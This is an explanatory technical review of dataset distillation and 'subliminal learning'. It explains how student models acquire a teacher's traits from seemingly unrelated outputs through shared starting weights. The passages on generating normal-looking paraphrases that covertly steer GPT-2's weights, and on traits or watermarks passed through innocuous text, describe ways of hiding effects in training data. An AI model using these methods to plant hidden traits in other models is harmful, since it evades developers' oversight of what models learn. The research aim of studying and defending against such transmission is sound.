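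$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \frac{\tilde{\eta}}{M}\tilde{X}^T(\tilde{X}\theta_0 - \tilde{t}) = \Big(I - \frac{\tilde{\eta}}{M}\tilde{X}^T\tilde{X}\Big)\theta_0 + \frac{\tilde{\eta}}{M}\tilde{X}^T\tilde{t}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Only the term with $\theta_0$ depends on the starting weights. If the real data have a single best set of weights, $\theta_1$ has to equal it whatever $\theta_0$ is, so the matrix in front of $\theta_0$ must be zero:

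$$\frac{\tilde{\eta}}{M}\tilde{X}^T\tilde{X} = I$$

The identity matrix has rank $D$, meaning that it acts in $D$ independent directions. The product $\tilde{X}^T\tilde{X}$ comes from only $M$ examples, so its rank is at most $M$. The two sides can be equal only if

$$M \ge D$$

Suppose a model has two weights, and their best values are (3, 1). One training step of size 1 on an example with input (3, 1) and target 1 takes the model from (0, 0) to (3, 1). From (1, 0), the model predicts 3 instead of 1, and the same step takes it to (−5, −2). No other step size would fix this, because the example can only move the weights along its own input, (3, 1), and the model needs to move in the direction (2, 1).

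Two examples solve the problem, one with input (1, 0) and target 3, and the other with input (0, 1) and target 1. A step size of 2 cancels the averaging over the two examples, so each example fully corrects one weight. The model ends at (3, 1) from any starting weights, such as (1, 0) or (5, −2).

Repeating the single example would not help either. Models that start at (0, 0) and (−1, 3) both predict 0 for the input (3, 1), so they take identical steps and stay the same distance apart, which means at most one can reach the best weights.

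An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a linear model of this kind would need at least 784 synthetic images. Ten images can still work well for a neural network with unknown weights, because many different weights give good accuracy and random starting weights are not completely arbitrary. Wang and colleagues concluded from the bound that it is better to use sets of starting weights that make networks respond to the data in similar ways.

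### Matching gradients and training paths

Later methods made synthetic images that depend much less on particular starting weights. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*, avoided differentiating through a long series of training steps. At each step they compare the gradient that real images of a class produce with the gradient that the synthetic images of that class produce. For the weights leading into one unit of the network, with gradients $a$ and $b$, the mismatch is

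$$1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The mismatch is 0 if the two gradients point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions. The method changes the pixels to reduce the mismatch, trains the network briefly on the new images and compares the gradients again. After a number of steps, it repeats the process with a new random network, so the images have to produce the right gradients for many different weights.

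New networks with random starting weights reached 91.7% accuracy after training on ten synthetic MNIST images, close to the 94% that Wang and colleagues got with known weights, though the network designs differed. This was partly because MNIST is easy, as ten well-chosen real digits gave 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, one synthetic image per class gave only 28.3%, compared with 84.8% for the full dataset.

Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, argued that small errors add up when a method matches only one step at a time. They first train many networks on real data and save each one's weights after every pass. A student then starts from one of these saved sets, $\theta^*_t$, and takes $N$ steps on the synthetic images. The method compares the result, $\hat{\theta}_{t+N}$, with the weights $\theta^*_{t+K}$ that the original network reached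 after $K$ steps on real data, where $K$ is much larger than $N$:

$$\frac{\|\hat{\theta}_{t+N} - \theta^*_{t+K}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+K}\|^2}$$

A value of 1 means the student is as far from the goal as when it started, and 0 means it has reached the goal. Changing the pixels to lower this value raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.3% with one image per class, compared with 36.1% for the best earlier method. With fifty images per class, accuracy was 71.6%.

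Trajectory matching optimizes images to move a student's weights towards those of a network that started from the same weights. The loss doesn't measure accuracy, but the student gains the ability to classify photographs as its weights approach the other network's. Because the researchers use many networks for this, the finished images also work for new networks with their own random starting weights.

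### Learned labels

The synthetic images in these methods had fixed hard labels. Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2019), in *Soft-Label Dataset Distillation and Text Dataset Distillation*, used gradient descent to adjust the labels as well as the pixels. A network with known starting weights reached 96% accuracy on MNIST after training on ten of these images, and almost 92% after training on five.

Five images can train a classifier to recognise ten digits because each soft label can contain information about several classes. For example, suppose one point on a line is labelled 60% red and 40% green, and another is labelled 60% blue and 40% green. A classifier that averages the labels, weighted by closeness, gives the midpoint 30% red, 30% blue and 40% green. It therefore classifies the midpoint as green, although neither point is mainly green.

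Some of the learned labels reflect similarities that a person would recognise. In the ten-image set, the image for "9" has its second-highest score for "4". Others are harder to explain. The image for "4", for example, scores slightly higher for "3" than for "9". The labels are optimized for their effect on training, so they need not describe what the image looks like.

Qin, Deng and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation*, asked how much the synthetic images contribute once soft labels are available. They chose real training images at random and labelled them with a teacher's probabilities. They compared this simple method with others, including trajectory matching, on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes:

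| Images per class | CIFAR-10, trajectory matching | CIFAR-10, real images with soft labels | TinyImageNet, trajectory matching | TinyImageNet, real images with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.3% | 21.1% | 8.8% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 65.3% | 46.3% | 23.2% | 27.2% |
| 50 | 71.6% | 62.1% | 28.0% | 35.6% |

The synthetic images help most when there are few images and few classes. On the full ImageNet dataset, with 50 images per class and the same kind of soft labels, networks trained on random real images reached 54.3% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for those trained on synthetic images. *DD-Ranking* (2025) also reports that random real images with soft labels beat distilled images in most of its comparisons. High accuracy after dataset distillation may therefore come more from the teacher's dark knowledge in the soft labels than from the synthetic images.

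In another experiment, Qin and colleagues kept the real images fixed and optimized only the labels by differentiating through training, as Wang and colleagues had done with pixels. They used no teacher, but the resulting labels were similar to the predictions of a teacher that had stopped training early.

### What the synthetic images contain

Synthetic images may look strange, but networks trained on real photographs can usually classify them. In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied sets of 100 images that four methods made from CIFAR-10. A network training on real photographs soon correctly classified all the images from trajectory matching and one other method, and 70% to 80% of the images from the remaining two.

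The network's accuracy on the synthetic images stopped improving after 150 training steps, while its accuracy on real test photographs was still rising. The predictions of networks trained on the synthetic images were also closer to those of networks trained only briefly on the full dataset than to those of equally accurate networks trained on a small part of it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the images mainly contain what a network learns from real data at the start of training.

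To find out what each synthetic image contributes, researchers removed one at a time, retrained the network and checked which test photographs it then classified less well. Removing one synthetic car mainly affected photographs of yellow cars, and removing another affected those of cars in car parks. The effects were similar when they repeated the training with a different random seed, and fairly similar when they replaced the other 99 synthetic images with real ones. Much of the images' content is therefore meaningful, even if a person cannot see it.

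Other results show that the images are not simply compact photographs. Some of their pixel values lie outside the range that a real image can have. In one method that, like the original, differentiates through training, clipping these values to the normal range lowered accuracy from 58% to 44%. The synthetic images also work best under the conditions they were optimized for, and adding 2 to 50 real photographs per class to ten synthetic ones sometimes lowered accuracy.

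### Transfer between networks

Network design is one of those conditions. *Generative Dataset Distillation Based on Self-knowledge Distillation* (2025) tested CIFAR-10 images, ten per class, on different designs.

Images made by trajectory matching with a small convolutional network trained that design to 64.3% accuracy, but VGG11 to only 50.3%, ResNet-18 to 46.4% and AlexNet to 34.2%. The paper's own method avoids this drop by training an image generator instead of individual pixels, and scores between 67.3% and 69.6% on all four. *DIVER* (2026) still calls poor transfer between designs a critical limitation of existing techniques.

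In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025) studied what makes transfer succeed, using four large pre-trained vision models. They trained only a linear classifier on top of each frozen model. They optimized the synthetic images to produce the same gradients in this classifier as real images. Because they drew new random weights for the classifier at every step, the images could depend on the frozen model but not on the classifier's starting weights.

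A classifier on the model DINO-v2 reached 75.0% accuracy when trained on one synthetic image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 83.0% when trained on the full 1.3 million images. The same synthetic images gave 65.4% on EVA-02, compared with 70.3% for images made for EVA-02 itself. Images made for CLIP transferred much less well to MoCo-v3, giving 39.5%, compared with 63.2% for images made for MoCo-v3. Transfer was generally better between models that represented more of the same images as similar. By this measure, DINO-v2 and EVA-02 were the closest pair, and CLIP and MoCo-v3 were the furthest apart.

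The researchers also made the images less specific to one model by building each from layers of increasing resolution, starting with the coarsest, which discourages fine patterns. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, skipping this layering lowered average accuracy by only 1.5 points on the model used to make the images, but by 10.7 points on the other models. Fine patterns in these images therefore seem to work mainly on the model that produced them, rather like the perturbations that Nakkiran built to fool a single network.

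### Synthetic text

Text is harder to optimize than images because words can't be adjusted by small amounts, as pixels can. Sucholutsky and Schonlau avoided this problem by optimizing embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Two synthetic "sentences" made of embeddings trained a network with known starting weights to 90% of its normal accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. These embeddings need not match any real words.

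*Technical Report on Text Dataset Distillation* (2025) describes how the field has since moved towards readable text. For example, *DiLM* (2024) trains a language model to write examples whose gradients match those of real text. *Synthetic Text Generation for Training Large Language Models via Gradient Matching* (2025) matches gradients using language models with billions of weights.

Fine-tuning a language model may not require readable text, however. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?*, altered the embeddings of ordinary web text so that training on them would lower a particular model's loss on real text. Fine-tuning on the altered embeddings worked about as well as fine-tuning on the original text, and sometimes better. This is a weak test, because the original text hardly helped either. On a set of mathematics problems,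 a small Llama model scored 32.7% before fine-tuning, 33.0% after training on the text and 34.2% after training on the altered embeddings. The model was also still trained to predict the original words, so only its inputs were unreadable.

The closest parallel to subliminal learning keeps the text readable and hides its effect. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, trained a language model, the generator, to paraphrase Wikipedia articles in ways that would change GPT-2's weights as they wanted. They first choose a score $\Phi$ that measures the desired change. GPT-2 then trains on a batch of paraphrases, each of which counts equally in the loss, with a weight $w_i$ of 1. The reward for paraphrase $i$ is

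$$r_i = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial w_i}$$

A paraphrase's reward is how much the score would rise if that paraphrase counted slightly more in GPT-2's training. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write paraphrases with high rewards. The method only compares complete texts, so it doesn't need to change words gradually.

In one experiment, Thrush and colleagues tried to produce a QR code of 21 by 21 squares in the weights of GPT-2's output head. Each square was black or white depending on whether training raised or lowered one weight. After GPT-2 trained for 96 steps on the finished generator's paraphrases, the weight changes formed a QR code that a phone could scan. The researchers ran this experiment only once, but in repeated experiments with a smaller target, a picture of the number 67, the best version got every square right. The paraphrases in those experiments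 still looked like normal rewrites of Wikipedia articles.

Training on readable text can therefore change a model's weights in a precise way unrelated to the text's meaning. These experiments always trained GPT-2 from the same pre-trained weights, so they do not show whether training another model on the paraphrases would produce the same picture.

### Data made for an effect

All these methods measure how the data affect a network and adjust the data to improve that effect. The owl teacher's outputs, by contrast, do not depend on any measurement of the student. Dataset distillation shows that data resembling noise can train a network well from one set of starting weights and fail from another, but it doesn't show that a teacher would produce such data without such optimization.

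Dataset distillation uses far fewer examples than subliminal learning. Ten optimized images can teach a network most of what it needs to recognise digits, while the student model in the owl experiment trains on about 10,000 replies to acquire one preference. Nobody optimized those replies as training data, so the signal in each may be weak, but it can still add up if the replies tend to push the weights in the same direction.

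The synthetic images usually teach the task that their labels describe, but the method doesn't require this. Wang and colleagues also made images that caused trained classifiers to mistake one category for another after a single training step. The QR code, likewise, had nothing to do with paraphrasing. The target can be any effect that researchers can measure and differentiate. Subliminal learning has no such target, and Cloud and colleagues use a theorem to explain why training on the teacher's outputs still moves the student towards the teacher's trait, which they attribute to the starting weights that the two models share.

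## Why shared starting weights let unrelated outputs teach a task

Cloud and colleagues illustrated their theorem with a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST. The network has ten class logits, one for each digit, and three auxiliary logits that don't represent any digit. They trained a student only to match a teacher's auxiliary logits on images of random noise. According to Blank and colleagues' summary, the student then classified more than half of the real test digits correctly.

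The theorem concerns the direction of the student's first training step. Later researchers have asked whether the explanation holds for a whole training run, and whether the teacher and student need to share all their starting weights.

### Learning digits from noise

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network takes the 784 pixels of an image as input, has two hidden layers of 256 units each, and outputs 13 logits, ten for the digits and three auxiliary ones. In each run, the teacher and the student start with the same random weights.

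The teacher trains on 50,000 labelled digits. Its loss depends only on the class logits, so the auxiliary logits have no target values. They still change during training because the network computes them from the same hidden layers as the class logits, and learning to recognise digits changes those layers.

The student then trains on 60,000 noise images, in which every pixel has a random brightness. For each image, a softmax turns the teacher's three auxiliary logits into probabilities, and the student learns to match those probabilities. The student never trains on images of digits, their labels or the class logits.

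Finally, the researchers show each student the MNIST test digits and take the class with the highest logit as its answer. The 100 students averaged 55.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, and their scores ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%.

The network's output head has two parts, a class head and an auxiliary head, which compute the class logits and auxiliary logits from the same last hidden layer. The student's loss does not depend on its class head, so the class head keeps its random starting weights throughout training. Anything the student learns about digits must therefore be in its hidden layers.

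*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* tests this with a network that has one hidden layer of 100 units and 20 auxiliary logits. The teacher classified 96.4% of test digits correctly, and the students had these accuracies:

| Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Same starting weights, only the hidden layer trains | 73.11% |
| Same starting weights, only the auxiliary head trains | 8.37% |
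| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |

Training only the auxiliary head could not have changed the accuracy, because the class logits don't depend on it. Blank and colleagues found that changing only the biases, the constants added to each unit, also left a student near 10% accuracy. To learn the digits, the student has to change the weights that connect pixels and units.

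### What the first step does

Let $w_0$ be the shared starting weights and $a(w)$ the auxiliary outputs for one noise image. The teacher's training has changed its weights by $d$, its displacement. $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs at $w_0$, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. If $d$ is small, then

$$a(w_0 + d) \approx a(w_0) + Jd$$

so $Jd$ is the change in the auxiliary outputs that the student has to reproduce. Suppose the student's loss is half the squared difference from the teacher's outputs:

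$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|a(w) - a(w_0 + d)\|^2$$

At the start, the slope of this loss is $J^T\big(a(w_0) - a(w_0+d)\big)$, or about $-J^TJd$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ therefore moves the student by

$$s = \eta\, J^T J d$$

The inner product of two directions is positive if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. For the student's step and the teacher's displacement, it is

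$$d \cdot s = \eta\, d^T J^T J d = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step can therefore never point away from the teacher's displacement, whatever the image shows. With a batch of images, the inner product is an average of terms that are all zero or positive. When the student matches probabilities instead, as in Kitkana and Arora's experiment, the formula has an extra factor, but the inner product still can't be negative.

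The same step also lowers the teacher's own training loss, $L_T$. Suppose the teacher took one small step of gradient descent on that loss, with step size $\varepsilon$, so that $d = -\varepsilon \nabla L_T(w_0)$. To first order, the student's step changes the teacher's loss by

$$\nabla L_T(w_0) \cdot s = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\, d \cdot s = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\|Jd\|^2 \le 0$$

This calculation is not specific to digits or noise. The teacher's loss could equally reward naming owls, and the student's data could be lists of numbers. The effect of the data depends on the student's starting weights, as it does with synthetic images made for one initialization.

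The calculation assumes that the weights of both networks change only a little, since otherwise $J$ would change too. It also assumes that both networks start from the same weights, because it uses the slopes of both losses at $w_0$. Finally, $Jd$ must not be zero, because if the teacher's training left the auxiliary outputs unchanged, the student would have nothing to learn from them.

### An example with two weights

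Suppose a model has two weights, $w$, and computes an internal value $h = w \cdot x$ from a two-number input $x$. Its auxiliary output is $h$ and its class output is $2h$. The teacher starts with weights (0, 0) and trains on the input (1, 1), for which the class output should be 4. Half the squared error is 8 at first. One gradient step with learning rate 1/8 moves the weights to (1, 1), where the error is zero.

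The student also starts at (0, 0) and trains on the auxiliary output for the input (1, 0), which is the first weight. The teacher's output is 1 and the student's is 0, so a step of size 0.5 moves the student to (0.5, 0). The inner product of this movement with the teacher's displacement is 0.5, as the formula gives. The student's class output for (1, 1) rises from 0 to 1, although the student never trained on that input or that output. Its loss on the teacher's task falls by 3.5, from 8 to 4.5, which is close to the fall of 4 that the first-order formula gives.

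The input (1, 0) contains no information about the second weight, so more steps on it would move the student's weights only as far as (1, 0). Training on (0, 1) as well would move them the rest of the way to the teacher's. Random inputs can cover all directions like this, which helps explain why images of noise can be useful.

Now suppose the student starts at (3, 0). Its auxiliary output for (1, 0) is 3, while the teacher's is still 1, so the same step size takes it to (2, 0). The inner product of its displacement, (−1, 0), with the teacher's, (1, 1), is −1, so the student has moved against the direction in which the teacher learned.

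The student has still moved closer to the teacher's weights. Its class output for (1, 0) has fallen from 6 to 4, and the teacher's is 2. But without a shared start, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a student will improve on the teacher's task. For example, a student that starts at (−1, 3) moves to (0, 3), and its loss on that task rises from 0 to 2.

The class output matters too. Suppose the student starts at (0, 0) but its class output is $-2h$ instead of $2h$. Training on the auxiliary output still takes it to (0.5, 0), because that training doesn't involve the class output. The student has learned a better internal value, but its class output has the wrong sign. For (1, 1) it gives −1 instead of 1, so the loss rises from 8 to 12.5. The 2 and −2 correspond to the weights of a class head, so a student with the wrong one does not share all of the teacher's starting weights.

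### Many small steps

Kitkana and Arora trained their student networks for about 300 steps, but the theorem covers only the first step. To study the later steps, they computed two gradients at the student's current weights. The distillation gradient came from the auxiliary loss on noise, and the trait gradient came from the classification loss on 10,000 labelled digits that neither the teacher nor the student had trained on. When the inner product of the two gradients is positive, a small step down the distillation gradient lowers both losses.

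The inner product was positive on 78% of steps. The average cosine between the gradients was only 0.0075, an angle of about 89.6 degrees. Two random directions in the space of the network's roughly 270,000 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative, so the alignment was very weak but stronger than expected by chance. The alignment was highest early in training, when the digit loss also fell fastest.

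To test whether this small alignment mattered, the researchers removed it. Whenever the inner product was positive, they subtracted from the distillation gradient $g_D$ its component along the trait gradient $g_T$:

$$\tilde{g}_D = g_D - \frac{g_D \cdot g_T}{\|g_T\|^2}\, g_T$$

The students' accuracy fell to 10.1%, although they learned to match the auxiliary outputs as quickly as before. The aligned component is thus a tiny part of the training signal, but without it the students did not learn to classify digits.

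However, the test may exaggerate the effect. The researchers removed the distillation gradient's help with digit recognition but left the gradient unchanged on steps where it hurt, and the digit loss did rise during this training.

They also tried a proposed defence called liminal training, which at first penalises the student for changing its outputs and then gradually lifts the penalty. This weakened the alignment early on, but the students still reached 49.0% accuracy.

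*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* offers an explanation for why weak alignment can last. It splits the change in the student's class logits into three parts. One has the same never-negative form as the theorem, another comes from changes in the networks' derivatives during training, and the third comes from the teacher's training on other images. The paper assumes, without deriving it, that the last two act as noise that averages out over many steps. A 1,500-step experiment is consistent with this assumption. The student's steps had a noisy but persistently positive effect on the digit task when the starting weights were shared, and an effect close to zero when they were different.

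The student's task can also become harder when the teacher's weights move further from the shared starting weights. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teachers with different learning rates for the same number of passes through the data. As the rate rose, the students' accuracy first improved, because the teachers were learning more about digits, then fell once the teachers' weights had moved far from the start. Zhang and Chen suggest that the linear approximation breaks down at that distance, and that many different weight changes can then produce similar auxiliary outputs.

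### How much of the teacher's change the outputs reveal

The inner product in the theorem can be positive but too small to matter. Its size depends on $Jd$, the effect of the teacher's displacement on the outputs the student matches. Zhang and Chen studied this with ordinary class logits instead of auxiliary logits.

They trained a network on both MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures, with ten logits for each. They made a teacher by training a copy further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started as another copy of the original network and learned to match the teacher's digit logits on pictures of digits. They then checked how often the student mistook trousers for sandals or the reverse, mistakes the original network never made.

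The results depended heavily on the type of network. In a fully connected network with only four hidden units, the student made these mistakes 41% as often as its teacher. Wider networks transmitted less, and small convolutional networks transmitted almost nothing. In a simulated quantum circuit, the student made the mistakes 95% as often as the teacher.

To explain the difference, Zhang and Chen computed the smallest weight change that would approximately reproduce the teacher's new digit logits. In the example with two weights, this calculation recovers (1, 0), the only part of the teacher's displacement (1, 1) that the input (1, 0) reveals. They then estimated what share of the trousers-and-sandals effect the recovered change would produce. The share was about zero for the convolutional networks, 0.11 for the narrow fully connected network and 0.73 for the quantum circuit. In the experiments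 with auxiliary logits and noise, a similar measure was always close to 1.

All these students started from the same weights as their teacher, so a shared start is not enough to pass on a particular trait. The theorem guarantees that the student's first step does not go against the teacher's overall change in weights. But that overall change can combine several changes, some of which may show up much more clearly in the outputs than others.

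The number of auxiliary outputs and the kind of input also matter. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, accuracy rose sharply as the number grew from one to ten, then levelled off. Students learned more from random noise than from real MNIST digits, and least from shuffled digits and a constant image. The paper attributes this to the wider range of internal features that noise activates. This makes sense for the constant image, which provides only one input on which the student's outputs can be matched to the teacher's. It is less convincing for the real digits, which may activate fewer features but should activate the ones that matter in the test.

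### Sharing the heads but not the hidden layers

In the original experiment, the teacher and the student share the starting weights of the hidden layers, the auxiliary head and the class head. In *Learning Through Noise* (2026), Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues tested which of these need to be shared. They used networks with two hidden layers of 256 units and gave the student new random weights in one part of the network before training it on noise.

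When either or both hidden layers started with new weights, the student learned less but could still classify digits if there were enough auxiliary outputs. A new auxiliary head severely reduced transfer. With a new class head, accuracy stayed at chance regardless of the number of auxiliary outputs.

Under the best conditions, students with completely new hidden layers did as well as their teachers, averaging 96.82% on MNIST over 20 runs, compared with 96.86% for the teachers. These students had 500 auxiliary outputs and trained on five million noise images. The researchers also froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head, so the two networks' heads stayed identical.

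For example, suppose the last hidden layer has two units, with values $h_1$ and $h_2$. The auxiliary outputs are $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$, and the class output is $2h_1 - h_2$. If the teacher's auxiliary outputs for an image are 5 and 1, its hidden values must be 3 and 2, and its class output must be 4. Any student with the same heads that matches both auxiliary outputs has the same hidden values, whatever weights it used to compute them, so its class output is also 4.

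If the student matches only the sum $h_1 + h_2$, its hidden values could instead be 5 and 0, which would make its class output 10. With 256 hidden units and 500 auxiliary outputs, there are more equations than unknowns, so the equations normally determine the value of every unit. With fewer outputs than units, the student can match only part of the teacher's hidden layer. Brockers and colleagues estimate that, for $m$ auxiliary outputs and $d$ units, about $m/d$ of the signal for each class survives. For 10 outputs and 256 units, that is only about 4%, which explains why students with new hidden layers need many auxiliary outputs.

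Although the student trains only on noise images, it must also match the teacher's hidden values on digits. Whether it can do so depends on its capacity. When Brockers and colleagues changed the width of the student's first layer, very narrow students could not reproduce the teacher's outputs, and very wide ones overfitted the noise images.

Within those limits, the student could have a different design from the teacher. Transfer still occurred when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer, and when the teacher was fully connected and the student was convolutional with almost the same number of weights, about 338,000. For the convolutional student, the researchers used noise with smooth patches of light and dark, because images with independent random pixels do not reliably activate convolutional features.

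### Why a new class head leaves accuracy at chance

The class head maps patterns in the last hidden layer to digits. Suppose its weights are random and unrelated to the teacher's. Swapping the weights for "3" and "8" gives an equally likely class head, as does any other reordering. Each of the ten digits is therefore equally likely to have the highest logit for a given image. Brockers and colleagues use this argument to prove that average accuracy must be 10%, however well the hidden layers distinguish the digits.

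A single student may beat chance by luck. If its hidden layers separated the digits perfectly, a random class head could attach the ten names to them in any order, and two correct names would give 20% accuracy. Students can therefore average chance accuracy even if something has passed from the teacher. Their hidden layers may have learned to distinguish the digits, just as the student with the reversed sign learned a better internal value.

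This helps to reconcile Brockers and colleagues with *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, which calls shared starting weights a strict prerequisite. In that paper, the student with different starting weights scored 9.52%, but all its starting weights differed from its teacher's, including those of the heads. The different class head alone would explain the score, so the experiment doesn't show that the hidden layers have to match.

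The teacher and student start with the same class head, but only the teacher's changes during training, which could make the two incompatible. Brockers and colleagues explain why they usually remain compatible. The class head has a list of weights for each digit, which defines a direction in the last hidden layer. These directions start out random, and with 256 units and ten digits, they are almost at right angles to one another. At first, the hidden values for different digits are mixed together, so the class head receives no consistent signal to turn. The hidden layers do receive a consistent signal, and they move the values for each digit along that digit's direction. By the time the class head's signal becomes clear, it points mostly along the existing directions, so the weights grow without turning much.

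The auxiliary head differs from the class head because the student can partly correct it. Brockers and colleagues added random noise to the student's auxiliary head before training. If $r$ is the noise's standard deviation divided by that of the original weights, their theory says that the cosine between the student's first weight changes and the teacher's shrinks on average to at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

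of its original value. Noise as large as the weights themselves would reduce it to 71%. The prediction matched the first hidden layer well, but alignment in the second layer fell faster. During training, the student's auxiliary head moved back towards the teacher's, though not all the way.

According to their theory, this correction can in principle let the student learn the task even with a completely new auxiliary head, as long as its hidden layers start with the same weights as the teacher's. If the hidden layers are new too, the student learns a scrambled version of the teacher's hidden layer and should fail on digits.

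### Failure with identical starting weights

Brockers and colleagues also found that transfer can fail even when the teacher and student share every starting weight. As they added units to the last hidden layer of both networks, the teacher's accuracy soon levelled off at a high value. The student's accuracy improved at first, then collapsed when the layer became very wide.

The main cause was drift in the student's auxiliary head. Training gives this head a useful signal, which keeps it close to the teacher's, and random noise, which turns it in irrelevant directions. In the researchers' approximation, the signal grows in proportion to the number of noise images $N$, while the noise grows in proportion to $\sqrt{dN}$, where $d$ is the number of hidden units. The noise relative to the signal is therefore proportional to

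$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}$$

A layer four times as wide has twice as much relative noise. As the auxiliary head turns, the student learns an increasingly distorted version of the teacher's hidden layer.

To check this, the researchers froze the heads. When they froze the auxiliary head, the student's accuracy fell much more slowly as the layer widened. Freezing only the class head did not prevent the collapse. Accuracy still fell somewhat with both heads frozen, so drift does not explain the whole decline. The researchers expect transfer to work best when the hidden layer has many more units than there are classes, but no more than about 1,000, though the exact limit depends on how the networks train.

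These failures do not contradict the theorem, which is about the start of training, but they show that it guarantees little about the end. They also limit how far matching heads can explain the effect, since heads that match at the start may not match later.

The student's accuracy also depends on the amount of data. With one auxiliary output, adding noise images raised accuracy to a peak of about 83%, after which it declined. With only 1,000 noise images per pass, adding auxiliary outputs raised accuracy only to about 29%. Harder tasks need a stronger signal. As the number of classes in handwritten-character datasets increased, the student's accuracy fell much faster than the teacher's.

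The theory still has gaps. It does not explain why accuracy dips when the number of hidden units equals the number of auxiliary outputs. It also relies on separate heads for the auxiliary outputs and the digits, whereas a language model uses the same last layer for numbers and animal names. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between language models with different starting weights, though it was usually weaker.

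## How ordinary-looking text carries a trait

In the digit experiment, the student trained on its teacher's probabilities. A student language model usually trains only on tokens sampled from its teacher, which give a rough estimate of the teacher's probabilities. Researchers have proposed several explanations of how training on these tokens could give a student a preference for owls. The explanations differ on which tokens matter and what changes inside the student.

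### What sampled numbers reveal

Suppose a model normally writes each three-digit number with a probability of 0.001, and the owl prompt raises the probability of "087" to 0.0012. Among $n$ numbers, "087" would appear about $0.001n$ times without the prompt and $0.0012n$ times with it. The first count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.001n}$. For the difference between the counts to be twice that size,

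$$0.0002\,n = 2\sqrt{0.001\,n}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 100{,}000$$

The student in the owl experiment trains on roughly 100,000 numbers, from about 10,000 replies with up to ten numbers each. It would see "087" about 120 times instead of 100, a barely noticeable difference.

But the prompt probably shifts many numbers at once. Suppose it makes half of the thousand numbers 20% more likely and the other half 20% less likely, so the favoured half makes up 60% of the teacher's output instead of 50%. Someone who knew which numbers were favoured could identify the owl teacher from a single ten-number reply about 63% of the time, and from fifty replies about 99% of the time. So a dataset can contain a clear signal even if each sequence looks ordinary.

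The student doesn't need to know the favoured numbers in advance. The slope for a hard label is again the student's probability minus the target, $q_i - y_i$. The target is 1 with probability $p_i$, when the teacher draws token $i$, and otherwise 0, so the average slope is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,q_i - y_i\,] = q_i - p_i$$

This is the slope for a soft label at temperature 1. Training on sampled text is therefore a noisy form of classical distillation, and the noise matters less as the dataset grows.

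This explains how the student learns its teacher's habits with numbers, but not why it names owls as its favorite animal. "Owl" is never the next token in a list of numbers, so the preference must come through the weights that the student uses for both numbers and animals.

### Watermarks

Research on watermarks had already shown that students learn invisible patterns from sampled text. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output so that software can recognise it later. In one common scheme, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a "green list" containing a quarter of the vocabulary. The model adds a constant, such as 2, to the logits of the green tokens before it samples the next token. If the green tokens together had 25% of the probability, adding 2 raises their share to 71%. Readers don't notice the change, but a program with the key can detect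 it by counting the green tokens.

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a student model would learn to produce its teacher's watermark by itself. The teacher, Llama 2 7B with a watermark, wrote 640,000 passages of 256 tokens. The student, another copy of Llama 2 7B, trained on these passages and then wrote text normally, without a key. A second student trained on the teacher's watermarked probabilities instead.

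The researchers measured the watermark by its p-value, the probability that text without a watermark would match the pattern at least as well. Unwatermarked text has a median p-value of 0.5. With a logit bonus of 2, the median p-values for passages of 200 tokens were:

| What determines the green list | Teacher | Student trained on text | Student trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the list is fixed) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
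| The preceding token | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The two preceding tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The student learned the simplest watermark almost perfectly from sampled text. The last watermark is much harder because the student has to learn a separate list for every pair of tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion pairs, while the training text contained only 164 million tokens. The student still learned something, and five times as much training on probabilities lowered the p-value from 0.1 to 0.012. So a fainter pattern needs more data, as in the example with "087".

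A watermark can leave a trace in a model even when it appears in only a small part of the training data. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Llama-7B model on 100,000 instructions and answers written by another model. When only 5% of this text had a watermark, they could detect it in the trained model with a p-value below 10⁻⁵. The model's average score on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

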